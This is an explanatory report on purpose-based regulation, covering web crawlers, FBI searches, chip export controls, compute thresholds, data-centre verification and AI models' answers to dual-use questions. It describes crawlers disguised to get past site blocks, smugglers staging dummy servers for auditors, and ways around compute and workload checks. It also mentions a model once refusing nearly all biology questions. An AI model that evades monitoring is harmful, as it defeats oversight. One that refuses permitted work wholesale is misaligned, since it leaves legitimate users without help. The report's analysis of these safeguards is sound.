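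No authority appears to have announced a fine under the new ban either, and many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities to enforce it. The maximum fine is higher than under the GDPR, at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. An act-based ban also makes a violation easier to prove. But the main difficulty with Clearview was that it kept its money and servers outside the EU, not that its conduct was hard to prove, since it advertised the size of its database. Americans did somewhat better because the company has assets in the US. In March 2025 a US judge approved a settlement, largely based on an Illinois law against collecting face data without consent, that gave the people affected a 23 per cent stake, worth about $52 million at the time.

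### What a website can ask for

Website owners can try to set their own limits. Since 1994 they have used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, which pages to leave alone. Owners write these rules for crawlers by name, so they can only distinguish between purposes if a company uses a different name for each. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages for training and OAI-SearchBot to collect them for search, so a newspaper can disallow the first and allow the second.

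A site can refuse the use of its pages for training Google's Gemini models by blocking "Google-Extended" in its robots.txt file. No separate crawler has that name, and Google's ordinary search crawler fetches the pages either way, so the site's records look the same whether or not Google respects the request. The setting does not cover the AI summaries in Google's search results. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition investigation into, among other things, whether publishers could keep their content out of those summaries without losing their place in search.

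The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a group called AI Preferences in early 2025. The group has been drafting a common vocabulary that sites could use to state, for example, that they allow search but not AI training. The statement would apply to anyone who fetched the content, so a site would not have to name every crawler. It would still be a request, and the standard would not prevent a crawler from ignoring it.

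A site also cannot find out how its data is used after a visitor copies it. Its server records only an internet address, the name the visitor gives and a list of pages. The visitor can put the copy in a search index today and a training set next year, or pass it to another company. Even a formal register of purposes does not close this gap. Companies that want to request personal details from the EU's planned digital identity wallet must register what they intend to use them for. Sokolov (2026) inspected three open-source programs for checking such details in *Who Assures the Verifier?* and found no single record that linked the registered purpose to the later use of the data, though he cautions that such records may exist in private systems.

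Site owners have therefore resorted to decoy sites. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, set up new sites that were closed to all crawlers, then asked the AI search engine Perplexity about them and got detailed answers. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from software posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is not crawling. Cloudflare's evidence could help resolve the first argument, but traffic data cannot settle the second, which is about how to classify a purpose.

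Reddit described a similar trap in a lawsuit that October. It had published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and says the contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. This method works for search because the post's contents appear in the answers. A model trained on a million posts may never repeat any one of them, so a test post is much less likely to reveal training.

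The legal force of these signals varies. In December 2025 a New York judge rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's argument that OpenAI had circumvented a technical barrier by ignoring robots.txt, and compared the file to a sign rather than a lock. In Europe a machine-readable refusal can remove the general exception for text and data mining. The EDPB suggests that developers exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, as one way to avoid collecting more personal data than they need.

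### Searches at the FBI

The best evidence on whether anyone can audit purpose comes from the FBI, which keeps records of its searches. Under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. FBI staff can search the bureau's share of this data for an American's name or email address only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. As with Van Buren's licence plate search, the same query can be proper or improper depending on the reason for it.

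For years many queries were improper. One analyst ran searches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the grounds that foreigners might be trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to meet the standard. The FBI's search system also included Section 702 data by default, so staff sometimes searched it without realising.

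The FBI began changing the system in mid-2021. Staff had to opt in to search Section 702 data. They needed a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more terms, and senior approval for sensitive searches, such as those about politicians. They also had to write down a specific reason before they could read what a search for an American had found. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82 per cent of the queries they sampled from before the changes met the standard, compared with 96 per cent of those from afterwards.

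| Twelve months to the end of November | FBI search terms about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

The 2021 figure is unusually high because the FBI was looking for possible victims of foreign hackers who had targeted critical infrastructure. An older counting method gave totals of 3.4 million search terms for 2021, about 1.9 million of them from that investigation, and 204,000 for 2022. Even without the investigation's terms, the number fell by more than 80 per cent. If the auditors' compliance rates applied to all searches about Americans, about 150,000 were improper in 2020 and about 4,800 in 2022.

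The FBI introduced the changes so close together that nobody can say how much each one contributed. The default setting probably explains much of the fall in searches, since it removed those that nobody had meant to run, without anyone having to judge a purpose. The written reasons presumably did more to raise the compliance rate, because staff had to think about the standard and auditors could compare the reasons with the case file, although a plausible lie could still pass.

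In April 2024 Congress went further, requiring a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search about an American and the Justice Department to audit all of them. The number of recorded searches fell by another 90 per cent. In October 2025 the department's inspector general concluded that widespread improper searching had stopped. But he also described a tool that had let staff filter the data by participant without the FBI recording this as a search, so the published figures had missed some of what staff were doing.

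Unlike a website owner, the auditors knew who had run each search, could read the case file and could have an employee's access withdrawn. The retailer with two million customer messages could give its own auditors much the same powers by keeping the messages out of training data unless an employee opts to include them, writes down why and records what the model was for.

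## Can rules on computing power reach what it is used for?

A company that sells or rents out chips knows much less about their use than the customer's auditors would. It sees an order, an address and a payment, plus some technical signals if it also runs the data centre. Under US export law, it is still expected to consider what the chips are for. Laws in the EU and California instead use the number of calculations that go into a model, whatever the model will do.

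### Lists, end uses and end users

US export controls begin with a list of items. For AI chips, the main criterion since October 2023 has been a total processing performance of at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scores about 5,000, so it is on the list, as is the much faster H100. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is below the threshold at about 2,400. A second criterion covers some slower chips that have high performance for their area. Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends mostly on where it is going and where the buyer has its headquarters.

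The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it wanted to slow the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The criteria for licensing chips include none of these purposes. A hospital in Shanghai needs a licence to buy H100s for cancer research, while the list alone did not require one for a weapons laboratory in the same city to buy H20s.

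Part 744 of the export regulations fills some of this gap with end-use and end-user controls. It can require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows it is for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, certain missiles, or military intelligence. The consultancy magazine ThinkSet says that "even a paper clip" needs a licence in such cases. Part 744 also contains the Entity List, which names companies and institutes that need a licence to receive American goods.

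The end-use controls depend on what the exporter knows. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it if an exporter deliberately ignored or avoided the facts. The Bureau publishes a list of warning signs for exporters, called red flags. One is a customer who turns down routine installation and training. Another is a product that does not fit the buyer's business, and the Bureau's example is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. The Bureau added eight red flags in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

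An end-use control therefore depends on the purpose the exporter infers. This gives the exporter an incentive not to ask questions, since it cannot be guilty of knowing what it never found out. The broad definition of knowledge reduces that incentive but does not remove it, because a court would still need evidence that the exporter deliberately avoided the facts.

The government can skip this argument by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about the A100 and H100. The government's stated concern was military use in China and Russia, but the letter covered sales of those chips to any customer in either country. A second letter, in April 2025, covered the H20, and Nvidia expected it to cost up to $5.5 billion. The Commerce Department used the same power in June 2026 to restrict access to two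 of Anthropic's models. A letter works quickly but binds only the company that receives it, so the government has to write a general rule if it wants to cover competitors too.

### Chips that train models for weapons

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau issued guidance on how Part 744 applies to AI training. An exporter may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if the exporter knows the provider will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another listed country, and knows the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applies if the provider decides to do such training after the chips arrive. Americans who knowingly support such training may also need a licence, even if they export nothing.

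The guidance gave exporters new red flags, such as a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the chips it has ordered. The concern is presumably that the chips may be going somewhere else. This red flag is good evidence of where the chips will be used, but it is no evidence of what a well-equipped data centre will train.

The guidance applies only if an exporter knows the purpose of a model that does not exist yet. The exporter can know this if the customer is a missile institute, but not if it is a company that gains its first military client two years after renting the chips.

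The government has since tried to control what happens after training. Its January 2026 rule on chips for China requires exporters to verify that the recipient will not pass model weights trained on the chips to end users not disclosed to the Bureau, according to the law firm Fenwick. The condition also covers cloud customers who rent the chips. It resembles Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal to restrict a model to its purpose, except that it restricts the model to a list of users. But officials would probably have to rely on an informant or a careless recipient to discover a prohibited transfer. Another condition, that an independent laboratory review every shipment before it leaves the United States, is easier to check.

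### Where the chips went

The best-known smuggling cases have involved lies about who would receive the chips and where, rather than what the chips would compute. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the destination of servers worth about $390 million. That November, US prosecutors charged four people over the export of about 400 A100 chips to China. The defendants had allegedly bought the chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had never been involved in a property deal. The mismatch between the company's apparent business and its purchases resembles the Bureau's example of a bakery ordering sophisticated computers.

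In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors alleged that the group set up dummy servers for auditors to inspect.

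Manufacturers can also be deceived. In 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned out to match one inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. A factory can hardly find out what its customers' customers will do. The Bureau's next rule, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), therefore gave chipmakers "objective, bright-line rules" for spotting risky orders. A factory must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is restricted, and one way to overcome that presumption is to show that the chip's transistor count is low enough.

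Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, because officials can see little of the trade. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Officials do visit some buyers for end-use checks, to confirm that the goods are there and that the customer uses them as stated. The Bureau completed about 1,500 of these checks worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, covering all kinds of goods. In 2025, according to the same think tank, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Since October 2022, the Bureau has also penalised companies whose governments block the checks. It can put a company on a list that makes trade harder after 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60 days.

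An end-use check works well for a machine tool, because an inspector can look at the parts it is making. But servers look the same whatever they are calculating, and they could be dummies that aren't calculating anything.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company could also use American chips without smuggling any. In 2009 the Bureau advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could legally buy H100s and rent them to a customer in Beijing who could not have bought them.

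Large companies made use of this. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider, and Nvidia said the deal complied with the rules, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. ByteDance and Alibaba had also reportedly trained their main language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

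Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau issued guidance at the end of May 2026 that such sales need a licence, and that a spokesperson said this had been the law since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) relayed a claim that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to such buyers. If the spokesperson and this claim are both right, even a simple test based on a company's headquarters did little to stop these sales while the government was not enforcing it.

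The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, partly because many people doubted that the Bureau had authority over cloud services. If enacted, the Act would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* defines cloud services to include those that let a customer train, fine-tune or operate an AI model, so the Act could cover access to models as well as chips.

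A scandal then made the subject urgent. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and US officials were investigating whether it was supplying Chinese customers. In November 2026 leaks revealed that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom some officials suspected of working for the Chinese government. He resigned on 12 November. She had reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Megaspeed said she had left in August 2025 and that it was conducting its own investigation (ABC News, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025*, 2026). It also said it took export law "extremely seriously" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*,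 2026).

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau, and had for months delayed adding the company to the Entity List. It also notes that two of President Trump's technology advisers, Elon Musk and David Sacks, cast doubt on the claim that Alice Huang was a spy. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list on 23 November. *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board set up an export control committee, to which its trade compliance staff will report.

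If the reports of a paused investigation are accurate, the government had a suspect and still did not act. A purpose test gives officials wide discretion, and a well-connected company can lobby them while they decide. Export rules based on numerical thresholds and the location of a company's headquarters leave less to decide in each case, though someone still has to enforce them.

### The rule of November 2026

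The Bureau published its rule on remote access a week after Huang's resignation. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not the Bureau, had drafted the text, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

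The rule sits in Part 744 among the end-use controls, and its introduction lists harmful purposes, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But whether an exporter needs a licence depends on how much computing power the data centre will provide, with a threshold of about 760 H100s, and where its customers or their parents have their headquarters. The exporter does not have to know of any harmful purpose. The rule therefore covers a Chinese hospital group with 1,000 H100s for cancer research but not an American company that trains a hacking model on 10,000 H100s, although other laws may apply.

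The "knowledge" standard remains, but it now concerns ownership instead of purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. Ownership can be well hidden, but it usually leaves traces in company registers, contracts and bank records, whereas a plan to misuse a model may exist only in somebody's head.

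Purpose matters again when a company applies for a licence, because the Bureau will judge applications case by case. The hospital group can then explain its cancer research. This division of labour seems reasonable. Who must apply depends on facts that a data centre can check, while the harder question of purpose goes to officials who can demand documents and consult intelligence agencies. But the arrangement depends on the Bureau having enough staff to read the applications.

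The volume threshold has gaps of its own. A customer could rent 750 H100s, which is just below it, and keep them running for a year. At 40 per cent of peak speed they would perform

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴

calculations, almost enough to reach the EU's line for its most capable models. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites with networks that let them share work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster. A customer that spreads its work over separate providers might avoid this, at the price of slower training. The law firm advises operators to consider keeping the chips for customers from the listed countries apart from the rest, which would also make them easier to count.

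Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about whether these earlier arrangements were legal are contestable.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because they might be passed on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported, which Stan says must happen monthly. The government had earlier considered a rule based much more on volume. According to Fudan University, a proposal that leaked in March 2026 would have sorted purchases worldwide into tiers by size, with the lightest treatment for orders below about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Officials withdrew it before publication.

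Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States stopped smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdrew licences for H200 sales to China, American computing capacity in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. This estimate covers only the amount of computing power available to Chinese companies, and a smaller amount could still go to the military first.

### How to recognise a recommender

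The exception for commercial recommender systems does depend on what the chips are for. The Bureau made it because, in its view, such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But Congress treated one recommender as a security concern in the 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The law also barred the new owner from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. The rule's own list of threats includes disinformation, which a recommender can spread effectively.

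This exception may matter a great deal. A B200 chip scores roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold, and ByteDance's 36,000 B200s would exceed it about a hundredfold. According to eWeek, ByteDance runs recommendations, advertising, search and AI assistants. If it told a data centre operator that all its chips were for recommendations, the operator would have several ways to check.

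| What the operator can look at | Typical recommender | Training a large language model | Why the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity over a day | Rises and falls with the number of shoppers or viewers | Near constant for weeks | Recommenders need training too |
| Use of memory | Large tables of users and products | Mostly weights and intermediate results | Some newer recommenders are built like language models |
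| Traffic to the outside | Millions of short answers to an app or website | Little, until someone copies out the weights | A customer can generate fake traffic |
| Code and data | Clicks and purchases | Text, code and images | The customer may encrypt them or refuse access |

The memory test is getting weaker. In 2024 researchers at Meta described recommenders with up to 1.5 trillion parameters and an architecture close to a language model's. A customer could also get around the activity test by serving recommendations during the day and training a chatbot at night, when fewer people are shopping and chips sit idle.

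The operator can also check quantities, as chemical weapons inspectors do. Suppose the online retailer with 5,000 H100s shows 1 billion pages a day, scores 500 products for each page and needs 1 billion calculations for each score. It then needs

10⁹ × 500 × 10⁹ = 5 × 10²⁰

calculations a day. At 40 per cent of peak speed its chips could do about 1.7 × 10²³, or more than 300 times as many. Recommenders use chips inefficiently, because they spend much of their time fetching data from memory. But even at a tenth of that speed, the retailer would have over 30 times the capacity it needs to serve its shoppers. The figures are invented, but a real operator could get real ones from the customer and ask what the other chips are doing. If the answer is that they are training the recommender, the operator can ask for the training records.

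All this requires access that a customer may not want to give. A cloud provider that reads its clients' code and data will lose some clients to providers that don't. The cheapest safeguard is probably to run exempt work on separate machines, under a contract that lets the operator inspect a sample of the jobs. A customer who wanted to cheat would then have to fake its records every day instead of lying once on a form. Data centres already face a general expectation to assess such risks, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

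### Counting calculations

Thresholds on training compute avoid the question of purpose, but someone has to work out the number. For most language models a simple formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each one, the model performs about two calculations per weight to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes

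6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵,

which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶.

The two thresholds trigger different duties. In the EU, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than models above the threshold usually are, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with annual revenue over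 $500 million, and so combines an act-based test with an entity-based one.

Compute appealed to legislators partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The EU's threshold was close to the estimated compute of GPT-4, the leading model when negotiators agreed on the AI Act. California's threshold had appeared earlier in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

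Purpose plays a small part even in rules on computing power. The EU's law counts computation used before a model's release for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", including fine-tuning and making artificial training data. A developer that generates a billion practice problems has to count the computation if the problems are for training, but not if they are for testing a finished product. This distinction is probably minor in most cases, but near the threshold it could decide whether a model is covered.

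Biden's order also set a threshold of 10²³ calculations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. This was an act-based rule that took account of the type of data, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention takes account of the type of chemical. It would have covered Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025. Training Evo 2 took about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, some 20 times the biological threshold but only a fifth of the EU's general one. As a precaution, its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, but the rule would have applied whether or not they had done so.

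Better methods steadily weaken any fixed number. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. The EU's Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months before December 2026. If the trend has continued, developers now need

10²⁵ ÷ 2^(28/8) ≈ 9 × 10²³

calculations for what took 10²⁵ then. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows how this happens. It activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is a third of the EU's threshold and about a sixth of the estimate for the original GPT-4, which it beat on many tests.

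Models like o1-mini also use much of their computing power at run time, and the training total leaves this out. A model with 100 billion active weights performs about 2 × 10¹¹ calculations for each token it writes. A 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ calculations, while 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10¹⁶, or 200 times as many. A user with enough money can therefore get better results from a model than its developer reported to the regulator.

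The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. Raising it would exclude more of the ordinary models that now exceed it (Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025), but including more of the efficient models would require lowering it. Because no single threshold can do both, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

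### What an inspector could learn from a data centre

Chip designers have already tried to make a chip detect what it is being used for. In 2021 Nvidia wanted to discourage people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum from buying graphics cards meant for gamers. Its RTX 3060 card detected the typical pattern of mining and cut its own mining speed by about half. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. By May 2022 a mining company had published software that restored full speed on nearly all of the restricted cards. The restriction failed even though mining repeats one known calculation, which makes it unusually easy to detect.

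An inspector of an AI data centre would start with simpler questions, such as whether the chips are where they should be. A trusted server can send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, round trip, must be within 500 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets owners monitor their chips, including their location. Location checks could help against smuggling, but they would not detect a customer in Shenzhen remotely using a chip in Singapore.

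Next, the inspector could find out what type of work the chips are doing. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working together and constantly exchanging updates. Answering users' questions produces many smaller, more independent jobs. Cloud companies already look for some kinds of work. Google, for example, scans customers' virtual machines for cryptocurrency mining. Training is harder to distinguish from answering if the operator tries to disguise the work, and the distinction has become less clear since developers began training models on large numbers of answers that the models themselves generate.

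To learn more, the inspector needs the code and the data. Developers will not hand these over, because the weights may be worth billions. Researchers have proposed a way around this that uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file. Anyone can compute the hash from the file, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, and changing a single letter changes the hash completely. The procedure would go roughly like this:

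1. A device on the network cables records hashes of everything that passes between the chips.
2. The developer declares what code and data it used.
3. The inspector picks some moments at random, and the developer supplies the files for them to a secure computer that both sides trust.
4. That computer checks the files against the hashes and repeats the work, to see whether the declared code produces the recorded results.

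The inspector would not have to repeat much. Suppose a developer secretly does other work for 1 per cent of a month, and the inspector checks 300 random minutes out of 43,200. The chance of catching at least one false minute is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent,

for less than 1 per cent of the original computation. This assumes that every false minute fails the check and that all the developer's chips are wired to the device. A second, undeclared data centre would defeat it, much as Syria's undeclared stocks defeated the chemical inspectors.

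Repeating the work exactly is also difficult, because small rounding differences can change a model's output. For models that are answering questions, Karvonen and colleagues proposed in November 2025 to fix the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words, so that rerunning the same model gives nearly the same text. In their tests, this almost always revealed within 300 tokens that a provider had substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model. An inspector could use such a check to confirm that the declared model had produced the recorded answers.

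The most ambitious designs build enforcement into the hardware. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a secure processor, which would check the chip's instructions and data and could block work that broke an agreed rule. The parties could update the rules if enough of them consented. The system could enforce a limit on the size of a training run, or require a safety test before a model goes into use.

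But the same researchers acknowledge that a chip cannot detect whether someone looking for software vulnerabilities means to repair them or exploit them. Until they find a flaw, both kinds of project may use the same model, code and even prompts. The vaccine company and the front company from the first example would pose the same problem if both trained a model on virus genomes. Inspectors with access to every file could establish exactly what each company had done and still not know its purpose.

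| Method | What it can establish | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by export officials | Whether the goods are at the declared address | In use, for a small share of buyers |
| Customer and ownership checks | Who rents the chips and who owns the customer | In use |
| Compute reports | Approximate size of a training run | In use, but developers report their own figures |
| Location software | Roughly where a chip is | Optional |
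| Classification of workloads | Whether chips are training, answering or mining | In use against mining, otherwise mostly research |
| Hashes and reruns | Whether the declared code and data produced the results | Proposed, with some parts tested |
| Hardware guarantees | Whether a chip follows a technical rule | Proposed |

In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed methods for verifying rules on large-scale AI. They found that governments could eventually verify such rules through six largely independent layers, although nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies. Three of the layers rely on chips and monitoring devices. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. An engineer who attends the planning meetings may well know whether the company intends to repair the flaws it finds. Defectors and informants exposed much of the Soviet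 biological weapons programme, but the defector Pasechnik reached Britain more than 15 years after the programme's expansion began.

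## Can an AI model tell why someone asks a biology question?

An AI company can usually judge why someone is asking a biology question only from the question itself, whatever the user wrote earlier in the conversation and some account details. A virologist, a student and a weapons maker could all send the same question. Developers at first trained models to work out what the user intended. OpenAI has since trained its models to pay more attention to what their answers would make possible, and Anthropic at one point blocked nearly all biology questions.

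### Two wordings of one question

Under the older approach, developers taught a model to comply fully with requests that seemed legitimate and to refuse those that seemed harmful. This was a purpose-based rule, and the model had to infer the user's purpose from the prompt. It worked fairly well against people who made their bad intentions plain.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how a model can fail to tell why someone is asking a question. The OpenAI researchers gave the company's o3 model two versions of a question about remotely igniting a material used in fireworks. Both asked for the same information, but one sounded slightly more suspicious. The model refused that one and answered the other in full, though either version could have come from a licensed pyrotechnician or a bomber.

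The older approach also allowed the model only to comply or refuse. Many biology questions are safe to answer in general terms but not in full detail, so the developer of such a model has to choose between turning away virology students and occasionally giving someone dangerous instructions.

### Grading the answer

OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion, trains a model to judge whether its answer is safe rather than whether the user means well. OpenAI used it in GPT-5.

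The training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, and tells it to consult the policy before answering. Another model discards any unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy text and uses the remaining examples to teach the new model three response modes:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe-completion, which gives general information without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not ban it
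- a refusal with a short explanation and safer alternatives, if even partial help would be unsafe

In the second stage, the model practises answering prompts and receives a reward for each answer. One automated grader scores the answer's helpfulness, h, and another its safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose someone asks for a detailed laboratory method involving a dangerous virus. With invented scores, the rewards might be as follows.

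| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full method | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| An overview with one detail too many | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| An overview without operational detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A refusal that explains why and suggests alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| A curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Because OpenAI multiplied the scores, a severe violation scores zero, however helpful it is. If OpenAI had added them, the full method would have scored 1.0 and the curt refusal 1.1, so training would have only weakly favored the refusal. Curt refusals also score lower than refusals that offer indirect help, such as warnings and alternatives, because the helpfulness score includes that help.

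OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. Under the old policy, the model refused prompts that asked for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or that closely resembled such a request. The new test is whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. For example, the model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms, but may not give a would-be thief practical guidance.

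This makes the rule largely act-based, and the act is the model's own answer. Scientists at the vaccine company and the front company who ask the same question should get the same overview. If the policy works, the overview is too vague to help with a weapon, but it may also be too vague to help with a vaccine.

Purpose still matters under the policy. If a user clearly states a harmful intention, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give anyone else. Like the declaration rule for renting chips, this catches only people who are candid about their plans, but it inconveniences legitimate users very little.

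### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with four answers to each prompt. More than half concerned illegal activity, and others covered subjects such as hate speech and private data. A model labelled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious from its text alone. Automated graders then judged whether each answer was safe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

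In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained and compared two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

| Type of prompt | Controlled experiment: effect of safe-completion training | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
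| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | Safer by 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, more helpful by over 1 point | Safer by 10 percentage points, more helpful |

The helpfulness ratings cover only safe answers. They rose for malicious users because the models offered warnings and safe alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training left safety about the same and raised helpfulness by roughly half a point. GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3 on these prompts. Graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The controlled experiment is better evidence about the training method than the comparison between these two models.

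OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models and designed the tests, so the human reviewers are a useful check. The reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing the policy. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 per cent of the comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent.

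### When a general answer is still unsafe

Safe-completion depends partly on the assumption that general information is much less dangerous than detail. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 805 prompts, divided into 115 sets, on subjects including weapons, hazardous substances, fraud and privacy. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Because the task stays the same within a set, any change in a model's answer should come from the apparent intent or the wording.

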